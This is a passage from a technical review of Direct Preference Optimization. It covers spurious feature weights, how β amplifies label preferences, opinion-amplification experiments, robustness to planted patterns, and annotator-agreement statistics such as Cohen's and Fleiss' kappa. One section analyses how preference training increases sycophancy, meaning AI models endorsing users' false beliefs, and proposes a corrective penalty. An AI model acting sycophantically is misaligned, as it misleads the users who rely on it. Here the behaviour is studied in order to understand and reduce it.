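A dataset's averages are not drawn at random, however, and one natural way of labelling produces the exception. Suppose the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model whose score depends only on quality, with each unit worth *a*. A policy with a quality weight of *a*/β and a spurious weight of 0 then gives every pair its true win probability. With unlimited data, the DPO loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so these weights minimize it. They are the only weights that do so if the features vary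 enough for Σ to be invertible. Logistic regression therefore recovers a spurious weight of zero, however strongly the spurious feature correlates with quality.

The linear approximation gives the same answer. When margins are small, a response with a quality lead of *D* wins with probability of about 1/2 + *aD*/4. Averaging over pairs gives μ<sub>c</sub> = (*a*/2)Σ<sub>cc</sub> and μ<sub>s</sub> = (*a*/2)Σ<sub>cs</sub>. With *a* = 1 and the moments above, these are 0.5 and 0.3, so unbiased annotators would produce the "exceptional" row in the table. The theorem is correct about typical values of μ and Σ, but it cannot show that unbiased labels lead to spurious weights.

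Moya and colleagues don't address this directly. Their setup gives the true preferences a spurious weight of zero, which is the case just described if the labels are Bradley-Terry. They also note, correctly, that the theory depends only on the statistics of the feature differences and does not require a Bradley-Terry annotator. This leaves open which labelling processes produce which statistics.

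Their appendix simulates the relevant case and two others. All three simulations used five quality features, five spurious features, 10,000 pairs, a β of 0.5 and 30 repetitions. In the version without an annotator, they drew the feature differences from a bell-shaped distribution with a nonzero mean. Margins stayed below 1, and the spurious weights rose towards the values the formula predicts. When the simulated annotator rewarded both kinds of feature, the formula with the correction for larger margins matched the result. When the annotator responded only to quality, and the spurious features were correlated with it, the overall size of the spurious weights rose past the prediction, then drifted down but finished above it.

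The paper attributes this last gap to margins that had grown too large for the approximation. It doesn't mention that the spurious weights would be exactly zero with unlimited data. Because the overall size of the weights cannot be negative, random error in a sample of 10,000 pairs will keep it above zero even if the true weights are all zero. The positive final value is therefore weak evidence that the model continues to rely on the spurious features.

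The rise and fall is more informative because the two-feature example shows it too. When the average spurious lead is 0.3, the first steps follow μ and raise both weights. With small training steps, the spurious weight rises to 0.118 × 2/β, when the quality weight is 0.303 × 2/β, and then falls back towards zero. A developer who stops training at the peak has a model with considerable spurious weight, even though the labels were unbiased and the optimum has none.

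### What breaks the cancellation

The most direct cause is annotators who reward the spurious feature. To the same approximation, the row with a spurious lead of 0.4 corresponds to annotators who give a weight of 0.81 to each unit of quality and 0.31 to each unit of the spurious feature. When two responses are equal in quality, these annotators tend to prefer the one with more of the feature, and DPO learns that preference from their labels. The LLM judges that favoured bold text when the content was otherwise identical would produce labels of this kind.

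If one model writes both better and longer answers, and a judge labels them on quality alone, length and quality become correlated but the cancellation still holds. It fails when which model wrote the response determines the label, as in the pairs whose chosen response always comes from the larger model. Suppose the larger model's answers lead by half a unit on average in both quality and length, and the two leads vary independently from pair to pair with the same spread. Length then predicts which model wrote an answer as well as quality does, so the two features get equal weight. The simulation without an annotator resembles this case more than it resembles human labelling.

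The cancellation also requires pairs in which the spurious feature and the quality feature differ by different amounts. In another appendix, Moya and colleagues train a reward model on comparisons among five items, using the same loss with β = 1 and no reference model. The spurious feature differs in only one kind of comparison, and there a quality feature differs by the same amount. Many combinations of the two weights therefore fit the data equally well, and training that starts both at zero splits the credit evenly between them. The labels come from a Bradley-Terry model with no spurious term, yet the learned spurious weight is not zero and does not disappear as the sample grows.

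### More data from the same source

The final weights depend on μ and Σ, which are averages over the process that produced the pairs. More pairs from that process make the estimates of these averages more precise but do not change the true averages. If the true averages imply a spurious weight of 0.156 × 2/β, the learned weight is a noisy estimate of that value when the dataset is small and becomes almost exact as the dataset grows.

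Moya and colleagues turn this into a result about deployment, meaning the conditions in which people use the finished model. They compare the trained model with the best model for those conditions, and split its shortfall into two parts:

$$\text{shortfall} = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q^\star) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

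Here *J*<sub>Q</sub> is the average log-probability of the correct label in deployment, θ*<sub>Q</sub> maximises it, θ<sub>train</sub> is what training would reach with unlimited data, and θ̂ is what it reaches with *n* pairs. The bound on the estimation part shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, apart from a small term from regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The shift part doesn't depend on *n*. The proof assumes bounded features and weights, small margins, and deployment conditions that don't differ too much from training.

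Whether a spurious weight does any harm depends on how the feature behaves in deployment. If the statistics of quality stay the same, the change in *J* between training and deployment is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,w_s\,\big(\mu_s^{\text{deploy}} - \mu_s^{\text{train}}\big)$$

In the two-feature example with a spurious lead of 0.4, the average margin on training pairs is 0.53. It falls to 0.28 if the better responses in deployment have 0.4 less of the spurious feature instead of 0.4 more. A test set from the same source as the training data won't reveal the spurious weight, because the weight causes no loss by this measure when the lead stays at 0.4. Zhao and colleagues state a similar bound on the error of a recommender system, proportional to the weight on the environmental feature times the size of the shift in that feature's distribution between training and testing.

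The theorem is nearly true by definition, since unlimited data from one source gives the best weights for that source, which may not be the best for another. The theorem doesn't show that the training source leads to spurious weights. If Bradley-Terry labels were based on quality alone, and there were enough pairs in which the features differ separately, more data would bring the spurious weight closer to zero.

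One of the supporting simulations is hard to reconcile with this. Moya and colleagues trained a linear model on between 200 and 50,000 pairs and then reversed the sign of the spurious features. Accuracy on the reversed pairs levelled off just below the 50% expected from guessing. But if the labels depend only on the quality features, as the listed settings indicate, ordinary logistic regression should keep most of its accuracy after the reversal. The experiment also capped the overall size of the weights, which can spread weight onto correlated features but would not obviously push accuracy below chance. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

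The neural-network test has a clearer explanation. Each response had a hidden quality score, and a Bradley-Terry model generated the preference labels from these scores. Instead of the score, the network received inputs built from ten quality features, each equal to the score plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, ten features that merely correlated with the score, and one shortcut feature that tracked the score with noise of only 0.15. A second network with fixed random parameters mixed these features, so no single input corresponded to one feature. The trained network had three layers and used the same pairwise loss as DPO.

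Moya and colleagues then measured accuracy on pairs in which the correlations between quality and the spurious inputs were reversed. The model picked the better response only about 25% of the time, and this barely changed as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. Adding pairs of equal quality with random labels, which the paper calls tie training, raised accuracy to about 70%.

The labels here depended only on quality, but the model's inputs measured quality with noise, which is why the result differs from what the Bradley-Terry argument would suggest. Even the average of all ten quality inputs has a noise of about 0.32, so the shortcut measures the hidden score better. An ideal learner would also rely on the shortcut as long as the training conditions lasted. Language models are probably in a similar position on many prompts. A small model can represent the length of an answer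 about bread accurately, but it may represent poorly whether starch or dry air causes staling. If so, length can gain weight as a stand-in for correctness even when every annotator ignores length.

### When comparison counts decide the ranking

A model may also be unable to express the preferences in the labels. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses this case. The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can give any probability to any response to any prompt. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. This limits the implicit rewards the model can produce.

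With unlimited Bradley-Terry data from a true reward *r*\*, they show that DPO chooses the implicit reward *r* in that limited set ℛ that minimises

$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(p^{*}_{x,y,y'} \,\|\, p_{x,y,y'}(r)\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of times the dataset compares responses *y* and *y*′ to prompt *x*, *p*\* is the true probability that *y* wins, *p*(*r*) is the probability that the reward *r* implies, and *d*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. If the set ℛ contains the true reward, the two probabilities can match on every comparison and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the model has to accept larger errors on some comparisons to reduce errors on others, and the counts determine how much weight each error gets.

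Their example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy starts with equal probabilities and has a single adjustable parameter *t*, which makes the probabilities proportional to e<sup>−*t*</sup> for A, e<sup>*t*</sup> for B and 1 for C. Gopalan and his co-authors give *t* no meaning, but a log-linear policy would have this parameter if its only feature were length, with A short, B long and C in between. Raising *t* would then favour longer responses. No value of *t* can rank the responses in their true order of A, B, C.

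Each kind of comparison pulls *t* towards a different value. With β = 1, comparisons of A with B alone would set it to −0.5, and comparisons of A with C to −2. Comparisons of B with C would set it to +1, because B is the better of the two and also the longer. The final value depends on how many of each the dataset contains:

| Comparisons (A–B : A–C : B–C) | Final *t* | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average reward |
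|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.43 | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | 0.40 | 21% | 47% | 32% | 0.90 |

With balanced counts, A, the best response, becomes the most likely. When B–C comparisons greatly outnumber the other kinds, the model learns to prefer length, ranks B above A, and earns a lower average reward than it did before training. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs, and that the model ranks A first when A–B comparisons dominate instead. For these rewards, the reversal starts when B–C comparisons are about 3.65 times as numerous as each of the other kinds. Changing β alters how much the probabilities change but not which response the model ranks first.

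The labels in this example are unbiased, there is enough data and the training algorithm finds the exact minimum of the loss. The model prefers longer responses only because it has no other way to fit the comparisons, and the longer response wins most of them. Balancing the counts doesn't fully fix the problem. In the middle row, the model ranks the worst response, C, above B because it can only favour A by shortening its answers.

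It is less clear how much this matters for full-sized language models, which have billions of parameters, while the example has one. Gopalan and colleagues provide indirect evidence from models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained these models with ordinary DPO and with a modified loss that adds adjustable offsets for rewards the policy cannot represent. Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered the smallest model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of choosing the better response, by 8%, while training with the modified loss raised it by 18%. The modified loss also did better than DPO on the two larger models. These results are consistent with limited expressiveness causing real errors, but the offsets could help for other reasons, and the experiment did not vary the comparison counts.

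## When DPO makes a pattern stronger than it was in the data

A trained model amplifies a pattern when its output favours a feature or an opinion more strongly than its training labels do. For example, if annotators compare many pairs of answers that are identical except that one uses a list, and they pick the list 60% of the time, a model that then writes lists in 60% of such answers matches the labels, while one that writes them in 98% has amplified the preference. A model learns a pattern as soon as training gives the feature some weight, but whether it also amplifies the pattern depends on the size of that weight, which in DPO depends heavily on β.

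### How beta turns a share of labels into odds

Take one prompt, two responses and unlimited labels, a share *p* of which favour the first response. If *m* is the first response's implicit reward minus the second's, the average loss is

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(m)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is smallest when σ(*m*) = *p*, which means that *m* equals log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The margin is also β times the log of the factor by which training has changed the odds of the first response against the second. Setting the two expressions equal gives

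$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derive a general version of this optimum for any number of responses, writing τ for DPO's β. If the reference model gives the two responses even odds, the trained model chooses the first one this often:

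| Share of labels for the first response | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 63% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the label odds exactly. At the default β of 0.1, DPO raises the label odds to the 10th power, so odds of 1.5 to 1 in the labels become about 58 to 1 in the model's outputs. Values of β above 1 weaken the preference.

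The result also depends on the starting odds. If the reference model uses a list in 20% of these answers and 60% of labels favour lists, training at β = 1 raises the share to 27%. That is still below 60%, so the model has learned the pattern without amplifying it. At β = 0.1 the share rises to 94%. With these labels and this β, the trained model exceeds 60% whenever the reference model used lists in more than about 2.5% of answers. Evenly split labels multiply the odds by 1, so they don't change how often the model uses lists, whatever β is.

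The same arithmetic applies to quality. If only 60% of annotators spot the correct answer, the trained model gives it 98% of the time, which is what a developer wants. Amplification does harm when the feature is spurious, or when the labels are split because people want different things. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of annotators in one dataset prefer paragraphs to lists. If those annotators always voted for paragraphs and everyone else always voted for lists, a model that started from even odds would, at β = 0.1, write paragraphs about once in four million answers. In the limiting case, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls "preference collapse", there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response and ignores minority preferences.

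These figures describe an ideal optimum, which assumes enough labels for the observed share to equal the true one, training that runs to the minimum of the loss, and a model that can change its odds on one prompt without affecting others. They also leave out responses that nobody compared. The loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so both can lose probability to a third. Stopping training early can still leave the preference much stronger than it was in the labels. For labels split 60 to 40, the optimal margin is 0.41, and if training stops at half that margin with β = 0.1, the model picks the first response over the second 88% of the time.

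The same applies to the spurious weights in the log-linear policy. When β is 0.1, the weight of 0.156 × 2/β from the two-feature example multiplies the odds by about 23 for each unit increase in the feature.

### Pairs that always get the same label

As *p* approaches 1, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) grows without limit, and so does the optimal margin. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use this case to show that β can fail to constrain the model. If one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model can match the labels only with an infinite difference in score, and the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability, however large β is.

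Few responses are so much better that everybody would prefer them, but a small sample of labels can easily be unanimous. If 80% of people prefer a response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. With one label per pair, the observed share is always 100%. For a pair with unanimous labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin rises, so each training step raises the margin, though by less each time. In the two-response case with a small, constant step size, reaching a margin of 4.6 takes about ten times as many steps as reaching 2.2.

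Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a toy problem with three actions and no prompt. The data had one label for each pair of actions. The first action was preferred to the other two, and the second was preferred to the third. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated every run ten times. After training, the DPO policy always chose the first action at every β they tried.

They also argue that DPO will drive a response's probability to zero if the response never wins a comparison, which is common when a dataset samples each response once. Their experiment on this point is less convincing because the dataset, as printed, contains no comparison involving the excluded action, and DPO's loss has no term for such an action.

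When many pairs share a feature, such as list formatting, some of those pairs can limit the weight the model gives it, unlike with a single response. If annotators sometimes prefer an otherwise identical answer without a list, adding weight to lists increases the loss on those pairs, so the weight settles at a finite value. If they always prefer the list, the weight keeps growing until training ends. A very large model may fit each exception separately, so that contrary labels do less to limit its general preference for lists.

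Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same optimum as DPO in theory, but its separate reward model offers some protection against this amplification. Developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits unanimous labels and gives finite scores, and the β penalty can then keep the policy near the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. They propose a loss called Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which gives each pair a finite target. Unanimous labels raise the log-odds by 1/(2β), and labels split 60 to 40 raise them by 0.1/β. At β = 0.1, IPO still amplifies a 60% preference, but only to 73%, compared with 98% under DPO.

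### Sycophancy and the covariance theorem

Sycophancy, or agreement with the user's mistaken beliefs, often grows during preference training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this should happen for a model trained against an explicit reward. Their β is the inverse of DPO's, so a larger value allows more change, and their β of 10 corresponds to 0.1 in DPO. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) also uses the inverse, while the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses DPO's convention. The formulas below use DPO's β.

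Shapira and colleagues use "amplification" to mean an increase over the reference model. This is a weaker condition than an increase over the labels. A model can agree with users more often than the reference model does, but still less often than annotators would like.

Let *g*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The policy that best trades reward against drift weights each of the reference model's responses by e<sup>*r*/β</sup>. The first theorem gives the resulting change in the behaviour:

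$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

Sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when agreeing responses tend to have larger weights under the reference model. If *q* is the share of the reference model's responses that agree, and *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>0</sub> are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses, the change equals

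$$\frac{q(1-q)\,(M_1 - M_0)}{q M_1 + (1-q) M_0}$$

Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor *q*(1 − *q*) is close to zero when the reference model is confident, which nearly removes the effect. How close to zero it must be depends on β. Suppose that every agreeing response has a reward 0.41 higher than every correction, the difference implied by annotators choosing agreement 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, a model that agreed in 2% of its responses before training would agree in 54% afterward.

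The second theorem covers weak optimisation, which in DPO means a large β. The exponential is then nearly linear, so the direction of the change depends only on average rewards. Sycophancy rises if the mean-gap condition holds, meaning that agreeing responses have a higher mean reward than corrections.

Two further theorems trace the gap back to the annotators. Only comparisons between an agreeing response *y*<sub>1</sub> and a correcting response *y*<sub>0</sub> can create it, so Shapira and colleagues define the bias on a prompt as the average log-odds of choosing agreement in such mixed pairs:

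$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}\right]$$

With unlimited labels that follow a Bradley-Terry model, the mean reward gap equals *B*. When the labels don't follow the model, the gap can differ from *B* by an amount that depends on how badly the model fits the mixed pairs. In one constructed case with four responses, the two have opposite signs, with *B* at 0.316 and the gap at −0.066.

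Because *B* averages log-odds, it can give a different result from a simple count of wins. Suppose that 85% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 15% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 51% of mixed comparisons overall, but *B* is −0.34. A model that starts at 50% agreement falls to 49.5% at β = 5 but rises to 98% at β = 0.1, because at the lower β the bad responses get almost no weight and the other agreeing responses get far more than the corrections. The mean-gap condition is therefore a poor guide at the values of β that DPO commonly uses. The paper's appendix gives an example of the reverse, in which rare but highly rewarded corrections lower sycophancy only under strong optimisation.

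The paper also conjectures, but does not test, that the bias comes from people labelling responses to prompts they wrote themselves. They may believe a misconception in the prompt, so their labels should favour agreement more than those of independent annotators.

### Tests with reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the reward gap is using factual questions with an added misleading belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of prompts.

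They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model generated *N* answers to each prompt, and they kept the one with the highest reward. As *N* grew, the kept answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original. The selection test supports the direction of the theory well because the effect appeared in both directions. The reinforcement-learning comparison covers only one pair of models.

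The 30% to 40% figure is less reliable. The two instructions could change tone as well as agreement, and nobody controlled for length or sentiment, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for encouraging answers.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda(x) = \max\!\left\{0,\; \beta\log\frac{M_1}{M_0}\right\}$$

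They prove that, among policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, this one is closest to the ordinary optimum in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If all agreeing responses have a reward 0.41 higher than all corrections, λ is 0.41 and the gap disappears. The proposal remains theoretical. It needs a reliable detector of agreement during training, and a model optimised against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

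### From explicit rewards to DPO

None of these experiments used DPO, but much of the theory also applies to it. The implicit reward *r* is defined so that a model trained with DPO is the reference model reweighted by e<sup>*r*/β</sup>, so the covariance formula holds for that model too. The formula alone can't predict the result of training, because the implicit reward is computed from the trained model.

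With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO's implicit reward matches the log-odds in the labels, so a positive *B* produces the same gap as it would in a reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum even when the labels don't follow a Bradley-Terry model, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. Unanimous labels violate that condition. They also make it impossible to calculate *B* directly from the data, because a pair with only one label has infinite log-odds. A developer would need several labels per pair, or a model that estimates the probabilities.

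DPO lacks some practical advantages of training with a separate reward model. A developer with a reward model can measure its preference for agreement before training the policy, whereas DPO produces no reward until the policy has changed. DPO also has no separate reward to adjust, so the developer has to apply the penalty as an offset to the margin in the loss. The theorems average over everything the reference model might write, but DPO fits its implicit reward only to responses in the dataset.

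### Eleven mixtures of opinion

A direct test of amplification needs training data in which the strength of a pattern is known. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built such data from American opinion surveys. They compared two groups at a time, divided by party, education or religion, and kept only the multiple-choice questions on which the groups' most common answers differed. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. For each division, they set some questions aside and made 25 rewordings of each of the others. They then made eleven training sets in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the examples.

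Three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, were each trained in five ways. One used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. The other four followed this with DPO, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or with both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers from the model and compares their rewards. In the main experiment, only the last stage of training used the imbalanced data.

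The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group's most common answer, among those that match either group's. The amplification score measures how much further from 50% this is than the share in the data:

$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5\\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5\end{cases}$$

If 70% of the training examples follow the first group and the model matches that group on 90% of questions, the amplification score is 0.2. The highest possible score for that mixture is 0.3.

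All five training paths amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data had covered. Supervised fine-tuning alone and the two paths ending in DPO amplified it more than the two paths ending in GRPO. The path made a larger difference than the model or the way the population was divided. The result held across random seeds and prompt templates, with unrelated task data mixed in, and in models that had already been instruction-tuned.

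The score counts only each model's most probable answer, which could produce amplification on its own. If a model gave one group's answer a probability of 60% on every question, the score would count that answer every time. Liu and colleagues recomputed agreement from the full answer probabilities to check for this, and the pattern remained.

The experiment also found strong amplification from supervised fine-tuning, which the odds formula does not explain. The formula predicts amplification from DPO at a small β, but supervised fine-tuning at its optimum reproduces the shares in the data, so a 60% share should stay at 60%. Some of the measured amplification must therefore have another cause, which may also affect DPO.

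Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplifies less because when most sampled answers are the same, their rewards barely differ and the model has little to learn from. DPO makes models confident, which would explain why DPO followed by GRPO showed the least amplification. If so, a low score may partly mean that the last stage taught the model little.

A second experiment fits the odds formula better. Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to give eleven copies of the Llama model different party preferences, from 0% to 99% agreement with Democrats, and then tried to remove those preferences. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data brought every copy back to about 50%, but DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started. The formula implies this result, since evenly split labels multiply the odds by 1. By the same formula, neutralising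 a model at 99% with DPO takes about 61% contrary labels when β is 0.1. In the experiment, the most extreme copies also needed a clear majority of contrary labels.

Liu and colleagues found that reversing a preference did not always erase it. They took models trained in two stages and scaled down the parameter changes from the second stage. About half of the affected answers flipped back (48% or 59%, depending on the direction) when the second stage had reversed the first stage's preference, compared with at most 1% that flipped when it had kept the preference.

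Two results limit the main finding. On questions the training data did not cover, the models' preferences still moved with the mixture, but less, and they levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples. When the models reasoned before answering, they still learned the imbalance but no longer exaggerated it much, and their agreement scores stayed close to the shares in the data. The experiment also asked models to pick a numbered option, so it does not show how strongly the same training would affect opinions in free-form writing.

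### Accuracy on contaminated data

Other evidence suggests that DPO is comparatively robust. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted artificial patterns in training data for three kinds of task. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from responses individually marked as good or bad. In some datasets, the chosen response contained an irrelevant word or date and the rejected one did not. In others, the correct answers came from an unusually narrow range, such as the numbers 1 to 5. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using a β of 0.1 for DPO, and measured accuracy on a wider range of questions.

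The table gives average accuracy across the three models at 10% and then 90% contamination. It omits two instruction-following tasks on which SFT and KTO scored almost zero and DPO scored at most 13%.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, irrelevant word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
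| Questions on a document, irrelevant word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Questions on a document, date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a document, answer late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions on a document, always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

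DPO was much more accurate than SFT in mathematics at both levels, and its accuracy fell by no more than 3 percentage points on any task. SFT lost almost 36 points when 90% of the chosen answers were "no answer". DPO did worst relative to the other methods on the three-word vocabulary task, where it lost 3 points while KTO gained slightly, and on questions about a document, where it was usually less accurate than SFT.

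In the document results, DPO was already at about 31% when only 10% of the data was contaminated, and raising that to 90% changed little, so contamination can't account for most of its deficit. Shuieh and colleagues interpret the results differently, as a sign that preference-based methods are more vulnerable to surface cues when a task depends on context.

DPO may have been stable because it changed the models less. Its accuracy on document questions was almost the same whichever dataset Shuieh and colleagues used, and its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was about a seventh of SFT's. Scores for the models before training, or after training on clean data, would help test this explanation, but the table doesn't include them.

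The difference between 10% and 90% contamination may also matter less for DPO than it seems to. If the remaining pairs never differ in the planted word, then in both datasets, whenever only one response contains the word, that response is preferred. No pair in either dataset then limits the word's weight, although the weight should rise faster at 90%.

Accuracy is also an indirect measure of amplification. A model that added an irrelevant date to every correct answer would fully amplify the pattern and could still have perfect accuracy. Shuieh and colleagues did not report how often the planted words and dates appeared in the models' answers, so their results don't rule out strong amplification. They show that a DPO-trained model need not be much less accurate when a spurious pattern appears in 90% of the data than when it appears in 10%.

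## How annotator agreement is measured

A single label per pair can't show how much annotators disagree, so some developers collect labels from several annotators for each pair and publish an agreement statistic. Published figures for preference data range from below 0.3 to almost 0.9. Much of that range comes from differences in what the annotators labelled, which statistic the developers used and which labels they kept.

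### Two annotators and 100 pairs

Suppose two annotators compare the same 100 pairs of responses. Each pair has a response A and a response B, and neither annotator may declare a tie.

| | Second chooses A | Second chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chooses A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First chooses B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which they give the same label, here (45 + 30)/100 = 75%. But two people who never read the responses would also agree fairly often. The first annotator chooses A 60% of the time and the second 55%. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose A on 0.6 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs and both would choose B on 0.4 × 0.45 = 18%, so they would agree on 51%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement above this chance level as a share of the most it could be:

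$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.49$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the raw agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the chance agreement. Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

With only two labels, chance agreement depends on how far each annotator leans towards A. If *a* and *b* are the shares of pairs on which they choose A, then

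$$p_e = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})(b - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

When the developer randomises which response is A, annotators with no habit of favouring one position choose A about half the time. The product is then close to zero, chance agreement is about 50%, and

$$\kappa \approx 2p_o - 1$$

For the table above, this shortcut gives 0.50 instead of 0.49. On randomised pairs without ties, kappa is therefore roughly raw agreement on a different scale, where 75% becomes 0.5 and 60% becomes 0.2.

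The shortcut fails if A always means the same kind of response. Suppose A is always the larger model's answer, and out of 100 pairs, two annotators both choose A on 85, both choose B on 5, and disagree on the other 10, with each choosing A on five of those. They agree on 90% of pairs, but each chooses A 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.44. If the developer had shuffled the names A and B, the same judgements would have given a kappa of about 0.80. Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines, in which annotators who guess pick the larger model's answer 90% and 50% of the time respectively. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes the same problem in safety labels, where the answer to a question may be "no" almost every time, and therefore gives raw agreement alongside the corrected figures.

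Even raw agreement depends on how ties are counted. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) had a group of trained experts and a group of outside annotators each judge 209 pairs, with "same quality" as an option. The groups gave the same label on 70% of the pairs and named opposite winners on 4.5%. When the researchers counted only pairs with a winner, the groups agreed on 77% and named opposite winners on 6.5%. The paper does not explain the remaining 16.5%, which are presumably pairs that only one group called a tie. Excluding those as well would raise agreement to 77/(77 + 6.5), or 92%.

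### Graded scales

Many annotators give grades instead of picking a winner, or say how much better the winner is. Ordinary kappa treats any two different grades as an equally bad mismatch. Quadratic-weighted kappa uses the squared difference between the grades, so a gap of 4 points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of 1:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between the annotators' grades}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

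When two annotators each use the grades 0 to 4 equally often, the average squared difference expected by chance is 4. If they agree exactly on half of the responses and differ by 1 point on the rest, the average squared difference is 0.5 and the weighted kappa is 0.88. If they differ by 2 points on the rest, the weighted kappa falls to 0.50. Ordinary kappa is 0.38 in both cases.

The denominator depends on how widely the grades vary. When annotators give nearly every response a 3 or a 4, their grades would be close by chance alone, so small differences are enough to produce a low kappa. The measure also treats the grades as evenly spaced, so the step from 0 to 1 counts as much as the step from 3 to 4.

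### More than two annotators

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. With a larger panel, researchers can average it over all pairs or use Fleiss' kappa. For each item, Fleiss' kappa takes the share of annotator pairs that agree, which is 1 for a unanimous panel of three and 1/3 for a two-to-one split. It averages these shares over the items and corrects for chance with the same formula as Cohen's kappa, except that chance agreement is calculated from the pooled label frequencies. Different people can label different items, but every item needs the same number of labels.

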